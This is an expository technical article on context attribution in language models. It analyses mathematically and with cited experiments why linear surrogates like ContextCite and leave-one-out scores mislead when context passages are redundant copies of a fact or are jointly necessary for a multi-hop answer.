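# Redundant and jointly necessary passages: where linear context attribution fails, and what interaction surrogates add

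## What does a linear surrogate say about how a model used its context?

People, or the software they use, usually give a language model material to read along with a question, such as search results, a contract, a manual or the log of an earlier conversation. This material is called the context. Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the context led the model to its answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) coined the term and proposed a method of the same name that researchers still use and compare against.

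To say that a passage led to an answer is to make a causal claim. The passages that caused an answer can differ from those that support it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence can produce an answer that nothing in the context supports. If the model already knew a fact from training, a sentence stating that fact may not have affected the answer. The test for causation is to remove a passage and see whether the answer becomes less likely.

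### Masks and the value function

Here, a passage is any unit of context that we can remove whole, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, contexts have 166 sentences on average, and the longest has 872.

A mask v is a list of zeros and ones, one for each of the d passages, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove". An ablation is one run of the model with the passages marked 0 taken out. The model does not write a new answer in that run. The original answer R stays fixed, and the run yields the probability that the model would have written exactly that text from the thinned context:

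f(v) = p(R | context under mask v, question)

Attribution for a single sentence of a longer answer uses the probability of that sentence given the question, the context with some passages removed, and the preceding part of the answer.

The value function gives the number recorded for each mask. The obvious choice is the probability f(v), but ContextCite converts it to log-odds, g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))), because a linear regression can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of probabilities.

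A complete table of the value function would give the effect of removing any combination of sentences. But it would have 2^d rows, or about 3 × 10^29 for 98 sentences. So one runs the model on a few dozen masks and fits a simple formula, the surrogate, that predicts the value for all the others.

### How ContextCite works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the context into d passages.
2. Draw n masks uniformly at random from all 2^d. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each passage, so a typical mask keeps about half of the context.
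3. Run the model once for each mask, record the probability of the original answer and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit the linear formula ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to these records with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
5. Read the weight wᵢ as the attribution score of passage i.

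The penalty in step 4 reduces the number of masks the method needs. With 32 masks and 98 unknown weights, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, but LASSO can still find the right weights if only a few of them matter. The number of masks it needs grows with k log d, where k is the number of passages that matter.

In practice, k seems to be small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from the contexts behind statements by Llama-3-8B and counted the sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For 95% of the statements, the count was at most 11 in news summaries and at most 6 in answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. This count would tend to miss a sentence whose content is repeated elsewhere in the context, since the model can still use the copy. Thirty-two ablations were enough to match or beat the competing methods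 in their tests. An attribution therefore takes about 32 times as much compute as the answer itself, though the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every sentence of the answer.

Fitting a sparse linear model to ablated inputs predates its use on prompts. LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifier outputs, does this too, but it gives more weight to inputs close to the original. ContextCite weights all masks equally, so its surrogate describes the model over the whole range of masks, most of them far from the prompt the model actually answered.

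The original paper used the scores to check an answer against its own sources, prune a long context, and find planted instructions in retrieved text. The method has since become a standard component and baseline. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) includes it among five interchangeable scorers in a system that traces an AI agent's claim back through earlier turns of a conversation. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests it on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models as one of four representative methods. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) keeps the random ablations and the linear form but learns to predict the weights from the model's attention, so a new example needs no ablations of its own. It applies this to the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its context.

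*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether ContextCite's scores could be used to tell if Qwen2.5-7B took a claim from retrieved passages or from memory. With 64 ablations per claim, the scores did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.507, against 0.5 for random guessing). ContextCite was not built for this task, but the result is a good reason not to read too much into a surrogate's weights.

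### The additive assumption

What does the linear formula commit one to? Take any mask and any set S of passages that it keeps. Now remove S. Every term of ĝ that belongs to a passage outside S stays as it was, so the prediction falls by exactly

Σ wᵢ, summed over the passages i in S.

In a linear surrogate, the effect of removing a set S of passages is the sum of their weights, regardless of what else is in the context. The surrogate therefore cannot show when passages in S are redundant or jointly necessary.

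Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry acknowledge that the linearity assumption "may seem strong", but defend it because linear surrogates have often predicted the effects of ablations well. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) provides some support from a related method. It saves computation by assuming that the scores of a paragraph's sentences add up to the paragraph's score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several documents, the summed scores and the paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97. I would not rely heavily on that figure, because most documents in a HotpotQA context are distractors with little effect on the answer, so the correlation over all paragraphs can be high even if the sums are far off for the few that matter. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) objects on theoretical grounds that such surrogates have no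 formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when pieces of context interact nonlinearly.

Sometimes, though, the assumption holds well. In the example that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to introduce ContextCite, Llama-3-8B gets the 98-sentence Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica and a question about the weather there in January. The model answers that temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26°C to −3°C in January and mentions temperatures around 15°C along the Antarctic Peninsula. With 32 ablations, ContextCite gives large weights to two sentences, 58.1 and 33.9, and the next largest weight is 3.06.

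One of the two sentences gives the monthly means at McMurdo, and the other gives the record temperatures on the Peninsula. The McMurdo sentence does not support the answer. It gives mean temperatures of −26°C for August and −3°C for January, which the model combined into a range for January. The removal test finds this misread sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might well have found nothing.

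When two sentences matter, a mask can keep both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plot the actual log-odds of the answer under random masks against the surrogate's predictions, and the points fall into four clusters, one for each case. Removing both sentences lowers the log-odds by close to the sum of the drops from removing each alone. This approximate additivity is expected here because each sentence supplies figures for its own part of the answer, so removing one has little effect on the part that depends on the other.

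### Random company and full company

When the assumption fails, LASSO still returns weights. They then need another reading, and the way ContextCite draws its masks provides one.

Suppose for the moment that there are very many masks and no penalty. The coin tosses for different passages are independent, so the columns of the regression are uncorrelated, and the least-squares weight of passage i is simply the covariance of g(v) with vᵢ divided by the variance of vᵢ. The variance of a fair coin is 1/4. The covariance is 1/4 times the difference between the average of g over masks that keep the passage and its average over masks that drop it. The quarters cancel:

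wᵢ = E[g(v) | vᵢ = 1] − E[g(v) | vᵢ = 0]

The surrogate's weight on passage i estimates the average effect of adding that passage to a random selection of the others, with every selection equally likely. This holds for any value function, additive or not. In practice, using a small number of masks adds noise to the weights, and the penalty pulls them toward zero.

The older and simpler measure is the leave-one-out score, the fall in the value function when one passage goes and all the others stay:

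LOOᵢ = g(all passages) − g(all passages except i)

Liu and colleagues define it with the log-probability of the answer instead of the log-odds. Computing it takes one model run per passage plus one for the full context, so they look for shortcuts.

If the value function is exactly additive, the two measures agree, since a passage then has the same effect in any company. If it is not, they can come apart a long way, because they look at different contexts. With 98 sentences, about 95% of random masks keep between 39 and 59 of them. ContextCite practically never observes the model with a nearly complete context, and leave-one-out never observes it with anything else. A large gap between the two scores, beyond what sampling noise and the penalty can explain, is therefore a sign that passages interact. (Agreement is weaker evidence, as interactions can cancel in the average.)

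The right measure depends on the question. The leave-one-out score suits someone who asks whether the answer would have stayed the same without a certain document, with the rest of the context unchanged. The weight describes how much a passage tends to contribute when half of the other passages are missing. This is a stranger thing to ask about, but it is useful if the full context is only one of many the system might have retrieved.

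Both measures can give a low score to a passage that is relevant and true. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. A model that learned this in training will give the same answer without the passage, so the passage can score near zero. A low score means that removing the passage made little difference, and finding out why requires further investigation.

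### Two ways to grade a surrogate

One can measure how well a linear surrogate describes a given answer by testing it on random masks that were not used to fit it. Two numbers recur in this literature.

The first is R², the share of the variation in the value function that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ (g(v) − ĝ(v))² / Σ (g(v) − ḡ)²

where the sums run over the test masks and ḡ is the mean of g over them. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and one that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. Some papers call this number "faithfulness".

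The other measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues borrowed from research on training data. For each test mask, one adds up the scores of the passages it keeps. One then ranks the masks by this sum and by the actual probability of the answer, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. ContextCite does well on this measure on its own benchmarks.

LDS depends only on rank order, so it is the same for probabilities and log-odds, while R² changes with the scale. Both are computed over random masks, most of which remove about half the context. A surrogate can therefore score well on either and still mispredict the effect of removing a single passage from the full prompt.

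### A question with a repeated fact

The two Antarctic sentences did separate jobs. Passages often do not, and a small artificial case is enough to show the ways in which they can depend on one another. The question is where the director of film X was born. The context has three passages:

- A names the director of film X.
- A′ names the director too, in other words.
- B gives the birthplace of that person, without mentioning the film.

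If the model knows none of this from training, it must get the name from A or A′ and then the birthplace from B, so it needs (A or A′) and B. Three of the eight possible masks keep enough context to answer the question: A with B, A′ with B, and all three together. Questions that need this kind of chain are typical of HotpotQA, and this example adds A′ as a redundant copy.

An interaction is the part of the effect of a set of passages that is not the sum of the effects of its smaller parts. For two passages i and j, with the rest of the context held fixed, it is

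g(both) − g(only i) − g(only j) + g(neither)

An additive value function makes the interaction zero for every pair, but here it is not zero. Without A′, neither A nor B alone helps the model answer, but together they give the answer, so their interaction is positive. When B is present, either A or A′ completes the chain, and the second adds little or nothing to the first. Summing their separate effects counts the director's name twice, so the interaction between A and A′ is negative.

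A and A′ are redundant because, given the rest of the context, either one is enough for the answer. When A′ is absent, A and B are jointly necessary, because the model needs both to answer. Trinh and colleagues use two tests that help distinguish these cases. They measure how much of the model's accuracy returns when it is given only the top-scoring passages, and how much it loses when only those passages are removed. If the passages restore the answer but removing them doesn't lower accuracy, the context contains a substitute for them. Passages depend on others if removing them lowers accuracy but they don't restore the answer by themselves.

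These labels depend on which other passages are in the context. The model can do without A only when A′ is present. A and A′ are substitutes only when B is present, because without B neither leads to a birthplace. How two of the passages combine therefore depends on the third, so this is an interaction of order three, where the order is the number of passages involved.

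## What happens to the scores when several passages state the same fact?

If every mask in the film example keeps B, the birthplace passage, the masks differ only in whether they include A and its copy, A′, which both give the director's name. Suppose the value function is L when at least one of these two passages is present and 0 when both are missing. L is then how much the answer's log-odds fall when the context no longer contains the name.

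### Two copies

Removing A from the full context leaves the value at L, because A′ is still there. The leave-one-out scores of A and A′ are therefore both 0. Someone relying on these scores would conclude that neither passage mattered, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

The linear surrogate does better. As before, its weight on A is the average value of the masks with A minus the average value of those without it. Every mask with A has the value L. Half of the masks without A still contain A′ and have the value L, and the other half have the value 0, so their average is L/2. The weight of A is therefore L − L/2 = L/2, and A′ gets the same.

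The average score over the four combinations is 3L/4, because three of them contain the name. Each passage is present in half of the combinations and so contributes L/4 to that average, which leaves a constant of 3L/4 − L/4 − L/4 = L/4.

| Passages kept | True value | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | L/4 |
| One of the two | L | 3L/4 |
| Both | L | 5L/4 |

The prediction is off by L/4 on every mask, so the mean squared error is L²/16. The value function equals L with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, so its variance is 3L²/16. Therefore R² = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. More model runs would not raise R², because no other linear formula has a smaller mean squared error on uniform masks.

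The two weights add up to L, the drop in the answer's score when both passages are removed. The surrogate therefore correctly predicts the effect of removing both, but it also predicts that removing either passage alone from the full context lowers the score by L/2, when the actual drop is zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that linearity may fail when many passages contain the same information, and they advise users to check the surrogate on held-out ablations, for instance with the LDS. This check is sensible, but it may not catch a single duplicate. In the idealised case above, the LDS is 0.82, which few users would find alarming. It falls to 0.61 with three copies.

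### More than two copies

With m copies, dropping one of them matters only if the mask also drops the other m − 1. This happens with probability 1/2^(m−1), so each copy gets the weight

w = L / 2^(m−1)

A random mask removes every copy with probability 1/2^m, which gives the value function a variance of L²(2^m − 1)/4^m. The m weights reproduce m·w²/4 = mL²/4^m of it, and the ratio of the two is

R² = m / (2^m − 1)

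| Copies (m) | Weight of each copy | Sum of the weights | R² | Masks that remove every copy | Chance that none of 32 masks does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 L | L | 0.67 | 25% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.25 L | 0.75 L | 0.43 | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.063 L | 0.31 L | 0.16 | 3.1% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.002 L | 0.02 L | 0.01 | 0.1% | 97% |

The common description of redundancy as credit splitting is accurate for two copies, whose weights still add up to L. With more copies the total shrinks, and with ten it is only 2% of L. Most of L then goes into the constant, which is L(1 − (m + 1)/2^m) for m copies, or 0.99 L for ten. The fitted formula is almost the same as it would be for an answer that the model gives without any context.

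The last column shows a separate problem. If none of the masks removes every copy, the recorded values contain no trace of the fact's effect, so no fitting procedure can recover it, even with interaction terms in the surrogate. This nearly always happens with ten copies and 32 ablations.

Five copies are a difficult intermediate case, because about one mask in 32 removes them all. Suppose the context has 98 sentences and exactly one of the sampled masks removes all five copies. That mask will also remove about half of the other 93 sentences. Because those sentences were also missing in the one run where the answer became much less likely, the data give as much reason to attribute the answer to each of them as to the five copies.

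### Collinearity and the LASSO penalty

Readers who have used LASSO may suspect that collinearity is the cause instead. When two predictors in a data set are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together, LASSO tends to keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily.

A separate coin toss decides whether each copy of a fact stays, so the copies are not collinear. Even if A and A′ match word for word, their columns in the regression are uncorrelated, apart from chance patterns in a small sample. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that these independent tosses make the regression "well-behaved", and their argument that a few dozen ablations are enough depends on this. But it also depends on the values following a sparse linear formula, and the values of an OR relation do not follow one.

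The penalty can still remove the copies, because their weights are small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always use the scikit-learn implementation with a setting called alpha at 0.01. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *Lasso*, the program looks for the weights that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (g(v) − ĝ(v))² + alpha · Σ |wᵢ|

where n is the number of masks. Suppose n is large. An independent 0/1 column has a variance of 1/4, so the part of this expression that involves a single weight is (w − w*)²/8 + alpha·|w|, where w* is the weight without a penalty. The minimum lies 4·alpha closer to zero than w*, or at zero if w* is smaller than that.

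With alpha at 0.01, the penalty sets any weight of 0.04 or less to zero. All m copies have the same weight, L/2^(m−1), so they all become zero once it falls to 0.04. This takes nine copies if the fact is worth 10 units of log-odds (L = 10) and six if it is worth 1. With only two copies, L would have to be below 0.08, so the penalty is rarely the reason that both score zero.

These thresholds depend on how the program prepares the data, and the ContextCite appendix does not mention any rescaling. Standardising the columns first would halve the threshold to 0.02, which would allow one more copy in both examples. Dividing the log-odds by the number of tokens in the answer before the fit would raise the threshold in proportion to that number, so for long answers the copies could drop out of the fit much sooner.

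### How often documents repeat a fact

This would matter little if contexts rarely repeated a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do, using two question-answering benchmarks built on long documents with charts and tables. The benchmarks' makers had marked where the evidence for each question is, and Yuan and colleagues searched for other places that establish the same fact on their own.

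A passage is a strict copy if it gives the same value for the same thing, and a loose copy if it supports the same conclusion at another precision or scope, such as "about a third" for 33%. For example, one question asks for the highest share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark cites a chart on page 7, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text of that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

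In MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDF files, 30 of 154 test questions (19.5%, 95% interval 14.0% to 26.4%) have a strict copy outside the annotated evidence. Counting loose copies raises the share to 22.7%. The share varies widely by document type. Across all the questions examined, including an earlier development sample, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports have a strict copy, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorials and workshops.

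The other benchmark, MMDocRAG, gives the model 15 candidate quotes per question. In 28.1% of its questions, a quote outside the annotated evidence is enough to establish a required fact. Including annotated quotes that repeat each other, 52.0% of the questions have some fact with two or more supporting quotes. A search engine picks passages for their relevance to one question, so it tends to return several that state the same fact.

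Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation from a written protocol. Two people independently re-annotated 60 questions, 30 from each benchmark, without seeing Claude's labels. Of the questions Claude had marked as having a copy, they confirmed all 15 from MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of the 15 from MMDocRAG. But they found copies in 2 of the 15 questions per benchmark that Claude had marked as having none. Correcting for this gives rates of 30–33% and 34–36%. The correction is rough because the miss rate is estimated from 15 questions per benchmark and could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. The rate in the development sample of 54 applicable questions was 42.6%, and the gap between that and the test sample is unexplained.

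Copies of a fact affect attribution only when they appear in the prompt together, and they often do. For half of the MMLongBench-Doc questions where another page repeats the fact, the top five pages from a standard keyword search include both the annotated page and a page with a copy.

### Masking one copy and masking them all

Yuan and colleagues then tested how a copy affects the removal test. They assembled 157 facts, of which 59 had copies and 98 were controls whose key words or numbers appeared only in the annotated region. They built six-page inputs for 154 of these facts, using the annotated page, the page with the copy if there was one, and distractor pages. They covered the relevant lines with grey boxes, first in the annotated region only and then wherever the fact appeared. One of the four models read the pages as text, with a placeholder for each masked line.

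The table covers the questions that each model answered correctly when nothing was masked.

| Model | Questions with a copy | Still correct, annotated region masked | Still correct, every instance masked | Difference (95% interval) | Controls still correct, annotated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2 (36.7–75.0) | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2 (26.9–66.7) | 20.4% |
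| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6 (22.6–59.4) | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0 (37.5–76.0) | 11.4% |

For 41–56% of these answers, the document looks irrelevant when only the annotated region is masked, but the answer fails when every instance is masked. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of correct answers, so the grey boxes themselves do not explain the effect. Most of the remaining answers, which survive even complete masking, had another source. For Qwen2.5-VL, the value was usually still visible in a logo, chart or picture.

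The samples are small, so the intervals are wide. Because Yuan and colleagues selected these cases to include a copy, the percentages describe what happens when a copy is present and don't measure how often copies occur.

InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance. The check excluded controls that the model could answer without the document and required that at most 20% of the rest survive the masking of their only evidence. The researchers read the surviving controls and found that the fact was still somewhere in the input for 8 of InternVL3's 11 and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19. The failure is therefore largely due to the same kind of redundancy, which their text search had missed. These redundant cases survive both kinds of masking, so they cannot have inflated the difference in the table.

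Copies of a fact can undermine EVICT, a method that masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the annotated region, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions with a copy, compared with 16% for controls. These rates are hypothetical, because only 18% of the regions the model actually cited overlapped the fact.

Some attribution benchmarks also rely on masking. DocAttriBench takes as the correct evidence the page element whose masking makes the answer least likely, and filters out ambiguous cases. Of the questions that Yuan and colleagues annotated, it retained 78 of the 115 without a copy but only 11 of the 30 with one. They did not have the filtering logs, so this is only an association. Still, a benchmark built this way would be expected to lose the questions on which single removals fail, which would make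 methods that rely on single removals look better than they are.

Abbas and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested whether a claim came from the context or from the model's memory. Across six models, leave-one-out scores reached an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, while removing the whole context reached 0.619 to 0.751. They believe redundancy is the reason. If another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, removing one passage causes only a small drop, whichever source the model used.

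Masking every copy of the fact shows that the answer depends on it, but does not show which copy the model used. That is a separate question about how to divide credit among the copies. Masking them all also requires knowing where they are, so Yuan and colleagues built a detector to find them automatically.

### ContextCite on documents with copies

Random ablations should work better than single removals, since a quarter of the masks drop both passages in a pair. Yuan and colleagues tested this by running the official ContextCite code with Qwen3-4B on the text version of the same six-page inputs. The passages were blocks of text, and each attribution used 128 ablations. They compared 24 questions that had a copy against 44 controls, all of which the model had answered correctly.

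The annotated block received an average score of 32.8 on the controls and 10.1 on questions with a copy of the fact. On the questions with a copy, all instances of the fact together received 30.6. The total is therefore nearly the same, but the annotated block gets about a third of what it would get alone.

This fits the OR formulas reasonably well. With two copies of a fact, they give each passage 50% of L, for a total of 100%. With three copies, they give each passage 25%, for a total of 75%. The measured values, 31% of the control score per passage and 93% in total, fall between these, as expected if most of the facts appeared two or three times. The match is weak evidence, though, because the controls are different questions with their own values of L, and the scores were not adjusted for answer length.

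The ranks are less certain. The best-placed annotated block came 13th on average when there was a copy and between 2nd and 3rd when there was none, but the interval around the 13 runs from 3.0 to 29.4. The rankings were also unstable, with a rank correlation of only 0.46 between the block scores from 64 ablations and those from 128, and some of the regressions gave convergence warnings. Yuan and colleagues report only averages for this reason, but a user who looks at one answer at a time can't average.

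### When a second copy still adds something

The OR formula assumes that a second copy contributes nothing once the first is present. The masking results do not show this, because they record only whether the answer stayed correct, and an answer can become much less likely while remaining the model's first choice.

Suppose that the second copy adds an amount d to the value, so that one copy gives L and two give L + d. The leave-one-out score of each copy is then d, its weight is (L + d)/2, and the interaction between the two is d − L. The fit of the surrogate improves quickly as d grows:

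R² = 2(L + d)² / (2(L + d)² + (L − d)²)

This is 0.67 when d is zero, 0.85 when d is a quarter of L, and 0.95 when d is half of L. A linear surrogate can therefore describe two copies quite well if repetition itself has some effect on the model's output. The size of that effect probably depends on the kind of repetition. An exact duplicate repeats the wording, a paraphrase states the same fact in other words, and partly overlapping passages share a fact but differ in other content.

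There is good evidence that paraphrases add to a passage's influence on the answer, at least on contested questions. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with documents that opposed the answer the model had given without documents. Each added document was a different source in one condition and a new paraphrase of the same source in the other. The paraphrases changed the answer in 70–77% of cases, compared with 63–68% for the different sources.

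The number of documents needed to change the answer is more informative. Where paraphrases changed the answer, they did so after 1.67 to 2.24 documents on average, depending on the model. If only the first version had any effect, this average would be exactly 1. Some later paraphrases may have been better written than the first, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a similar effect with facts about invented people, places and organisations, which no model could have learned in training. The 13 open-weight models they tested had to choose between two conflicting values from different sources. The models generally chose the value from a government agency or a newspaper over one from a private person or a social media account, but repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

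In both experiments, the repeated claim conflicted with either a contrary opinion or a contrary source. The models' answers were still uncertain after the first copy, so a second could change them. It is less clear that a second copy adds much when the question is a plain lookup and nothing in the context contradicts the first. Repetition is not always effective even when there is a conflict. When Naphade began with one document on each side, additional paraphrases lost their effect faster than additional independent sources for Llama-3.1-70B, though smaller models did not consistently show this.

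Exact duplicates are probably the minority in real documents. Yuan and colleagues found that the most common copies were restatements, followed by summaries and numbers that recur in several financial statements. In 16 of the 30 test questions with a strict copy, one of the copies was in a different medium from the annotated evidence, typically a sentence that states a value shown in a chart. String matching would miss many of these copies.

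Partial overlap is common among retrieved documents too. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) leaves out one step of a standard attribution method because the step assumes that documents contribute independently, and the documents in the study often shared content.

Overlapping passages get unequal scores. Suppose passage A gives the exact figure and adds L to the log-odds, while a looser passage adds L/2 alone and nothing once A is present. The leave-one-out scores are L/2 for A and 0 for the looser passage. The linear weights are 3L/4 and L/4, and R² is 0.91, much higher than for two equal copies. The zero is correct for this context, but if the search had missed A, the looser passage would have added L/2 to the log-odds.

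## What happens when the answer needs several passages together?

Without the copy A′, the film example has only A, which names the director of film X, and B, which gives that person's birthplace. If the model knows neither fact from training, the value function is L when a mask keeps both passages and 0 otherwise.

Removing either A or B alone from the full context lowers the value from L to 0, so each leave-one-out score is L. The two scores add up to 2L, although removing both passages lowers the value by only L.

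The linear weight of A is the average value of the masks that keep A minus the average value of those that drop it. Half of the masks that keep A also keep B and have the value L, and the other half have the value 0, so the first average is L/2. The second is 0, so A has a weight of L/2, and by symmetry so does B. Each passage is kept in half of the masks, so each contributes L/4 to the average prediction. The average value over all four masks is also L/4, so the constant must be −L/4. The surrogate therefore predicts −L/4 with neither passage, L/4 with one and 3L/4 with both. Each prediction is off by L/4, so R² is again 2/3.

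### The same weights for opposite relations

Two copies of a fact also get L/2 each. So do two passages that each contribute half of L independently.

| Relation between the two passages | Value with neither, one, both | Weight of each | Constant | R² | Actual drop after removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0, L, L | L/2 | L/4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Additive | 0, L/2, L | L/2 | 0 | 1 | L/2 |
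| Jointly necessary | 0, 0, L | L/2 | −L/4 | 0.67 | L |

Suppose someone wants to shorten a prompt and sees two passages with equal, high scores. Dropping one is harmless if the passages are redundant, but it destroys the answer if they are jointly necessary. The scores are the same in both cases, and running more ablations only estimates the same weights more precisely. Testing the surrogate on held-out masks can show that the passages interact, because R² may be low, but it can't distinguish the two relations here, since R² is 0.67 and the LDS is 0.82 for both.

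The linear surrogates for a redundant pair and a jointly necessary pair have the same weights and differ only in the constant, which is the surrogate's prediction for an empty context. ContextCite fits this constant, but the algorithm Cohen-Wang and colleagues give returns only the weights. With a single pair, one could compare the constant with a real run on no context. It would be too high for redundant passages and too low for jointly necessary ones. In a long context, the constant combines the errors from every interacting group, so a redundant pair can cancel a jointly necessary one. Leave-one-out scores are more useful because each belongs to a particular passage. They are lower than the weights for the redundant pair (0 against L/2) and higher for the jointly necessary pair (L against L/2).

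This confusion is not limited to pairs. For any value function g, one can define a mirror image

g*(v) = g(all passages) + g(no passages) − g(opposite of v)

where the opposite of v keeps exactly the passages that v removes. Both functions have the same values for the full context and for the empty one. Fair coin tosses produce a mask and its opposite equally often, and it follows that g and g* have the same weights and the same R². When the value function is a simple on/off relation, taking the mirror image turns every "and" into an "or" and every "or" into an "and".

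The original film example required (A or A′) and B. Its weights are 3L/4 for B and L/4 each for A and A′, with an R² of 0.73. The mirror image, B or (A and A′), would arise if one passage stated where the director of film X was born and two others gave the director's name and birthplace separately. The weights would be the same, with 3L/4 for the single passage and L/4 for each of the other two. Removing the top-scoring passage makes the answer fail in the first context but not in the second, where the other two passages together can replace it.

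Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, tried to build this dependence into the scores. Their example is a HotpotQA passage that seems useless alone but becomes useful next to another. To produce training data, they had the reasoning model o1 cite a passage for each step of its reasoning, then had GPT-4o rate every passage from 1 to 5 by its role in that reasoning. A small model trained on these ratings placed 98% of the supporting HotpotQA passages in its top five, compared with 86% when GPT-4o ranked the passages by relevance. This is a good way to choose passages for a prompt, but the ratings come from written reasoning instead of ablations, and the trained model scores each passage separately. It would give B the same rating whether or not A was in the context, although B is useless without A.

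### Longer chains and smaller passages

A multi-hop question needs a chain of facts, and each step in the chain is a hop. MuSiQue is a benchmark of such questions, with up to four hops each. Of the 2,066 questions that *ConRAG* (2026) examined, 568 have three hops and 246 have four.

A chain supports the answer only when every link is kept, just as copies of a fact stop supporting it only when every copy is removed, so the formulas for copies also apply to a chain with the same number of links. In a chain of four hops, each link has a weight of L/8, and R² is 0.27. On average, 2 of 32 random masks keep the whole chain. There is a 13% chance that none does, in which case the weights can't reveal the chain. Leave-one-out scores don't have this problem because they start from the full context, where the chain is complete, so every link scores L regardless of the chain's length.

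The number of jointly necessary passages also depends on how the text is split. A paragraph that counts as one necessary passage can become two or three when each sentence is a separate passage, because a sentence that begins with "he" may be useless without the one before it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried treating each word as a passage on DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a text. ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than with sentences. They suggest that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, but note that an answer may instead rely on many more words than sentences.

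### A question about King Crimson

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report the top four scores for a randomly chosen HotpotQA question, which asks for an artist who has worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B both name Steven Wilson and his album *Grace for Drowning*.

| What the sentence states | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| *Grace for Drowning* is a solo album by Steven Wilson | 1.82 | 4.88 |
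| It came out on 26 September 2011 | 1.79 | 7.96 |
| A sentence from the article on Steven Wilson | 1.71 | not in top four |
| He has worked with King Crimson and other artists | 1.46 | 5.17 |
| The album received a nomination at the 54th Grammy Awards | not in top four | 2.93 |

The four scores for Llama-3-8B are nearly equal, and on their own they can't rule out any of three idealised cases, which ignore sampling noise and the LASSO penalty. If the answer needed all four sentences, each would have a weight of L/8, which puts L at about 13.6. If any one sentence were enough, the weights and L would be the same as in the first case. If the effects were additive, the total would be only 6.8. Removing just the King Crimson sentence would lower the log-odds by about 13.6 in the first case, by nothing in the second and by 1.46 in the third.

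The text suggests a mixture. The release date and the King Crimson sentence refer to the album and the artist only as "it" and "he", so they are useful only alongside other sentences. But the question already mentions King Crimson and 2011, so the model only has to find a name and a title. The first sentence in the table contains both and may be enough on its own.

The uneven scores for Llama-3-70B are no easier to interpret. The release date scores highest, but by the same argument in reverse, a high score can belong to a sentence the answer needs or to one that the others can replace. The Grammy sentence could partly replace the release date, since a model that knows when the ceremony took place could work out the year.

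### Do models need the evidence that annotators mark?

HotpotQA and MuSiQue come with annotations of the evidence for each question. The annotated passages are not necessarily jointly necessary, so checking whether an attribution method finds them may not be a good way to judge it, even if the method looks for interactions.

One HotpotQA question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One paragraph identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and another gives her government position. In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) used an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies a statement, to test pairs of paragraphs. Across 200 questions, the average probability that the text implied the correct answer was 0.540 with both paragraphs marked as supporting the answer, 0.127 with one of them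 and an irrelevant paragraph, and 0.025 with two irrelevant ones. If 0.127 holds for either marked paragraph, the interaction, meaning the rise beyond the sum of their separate effects, is 0.540 − 2 × 0.127 + 0.025 = 0.311, which is 60% of the total rise.

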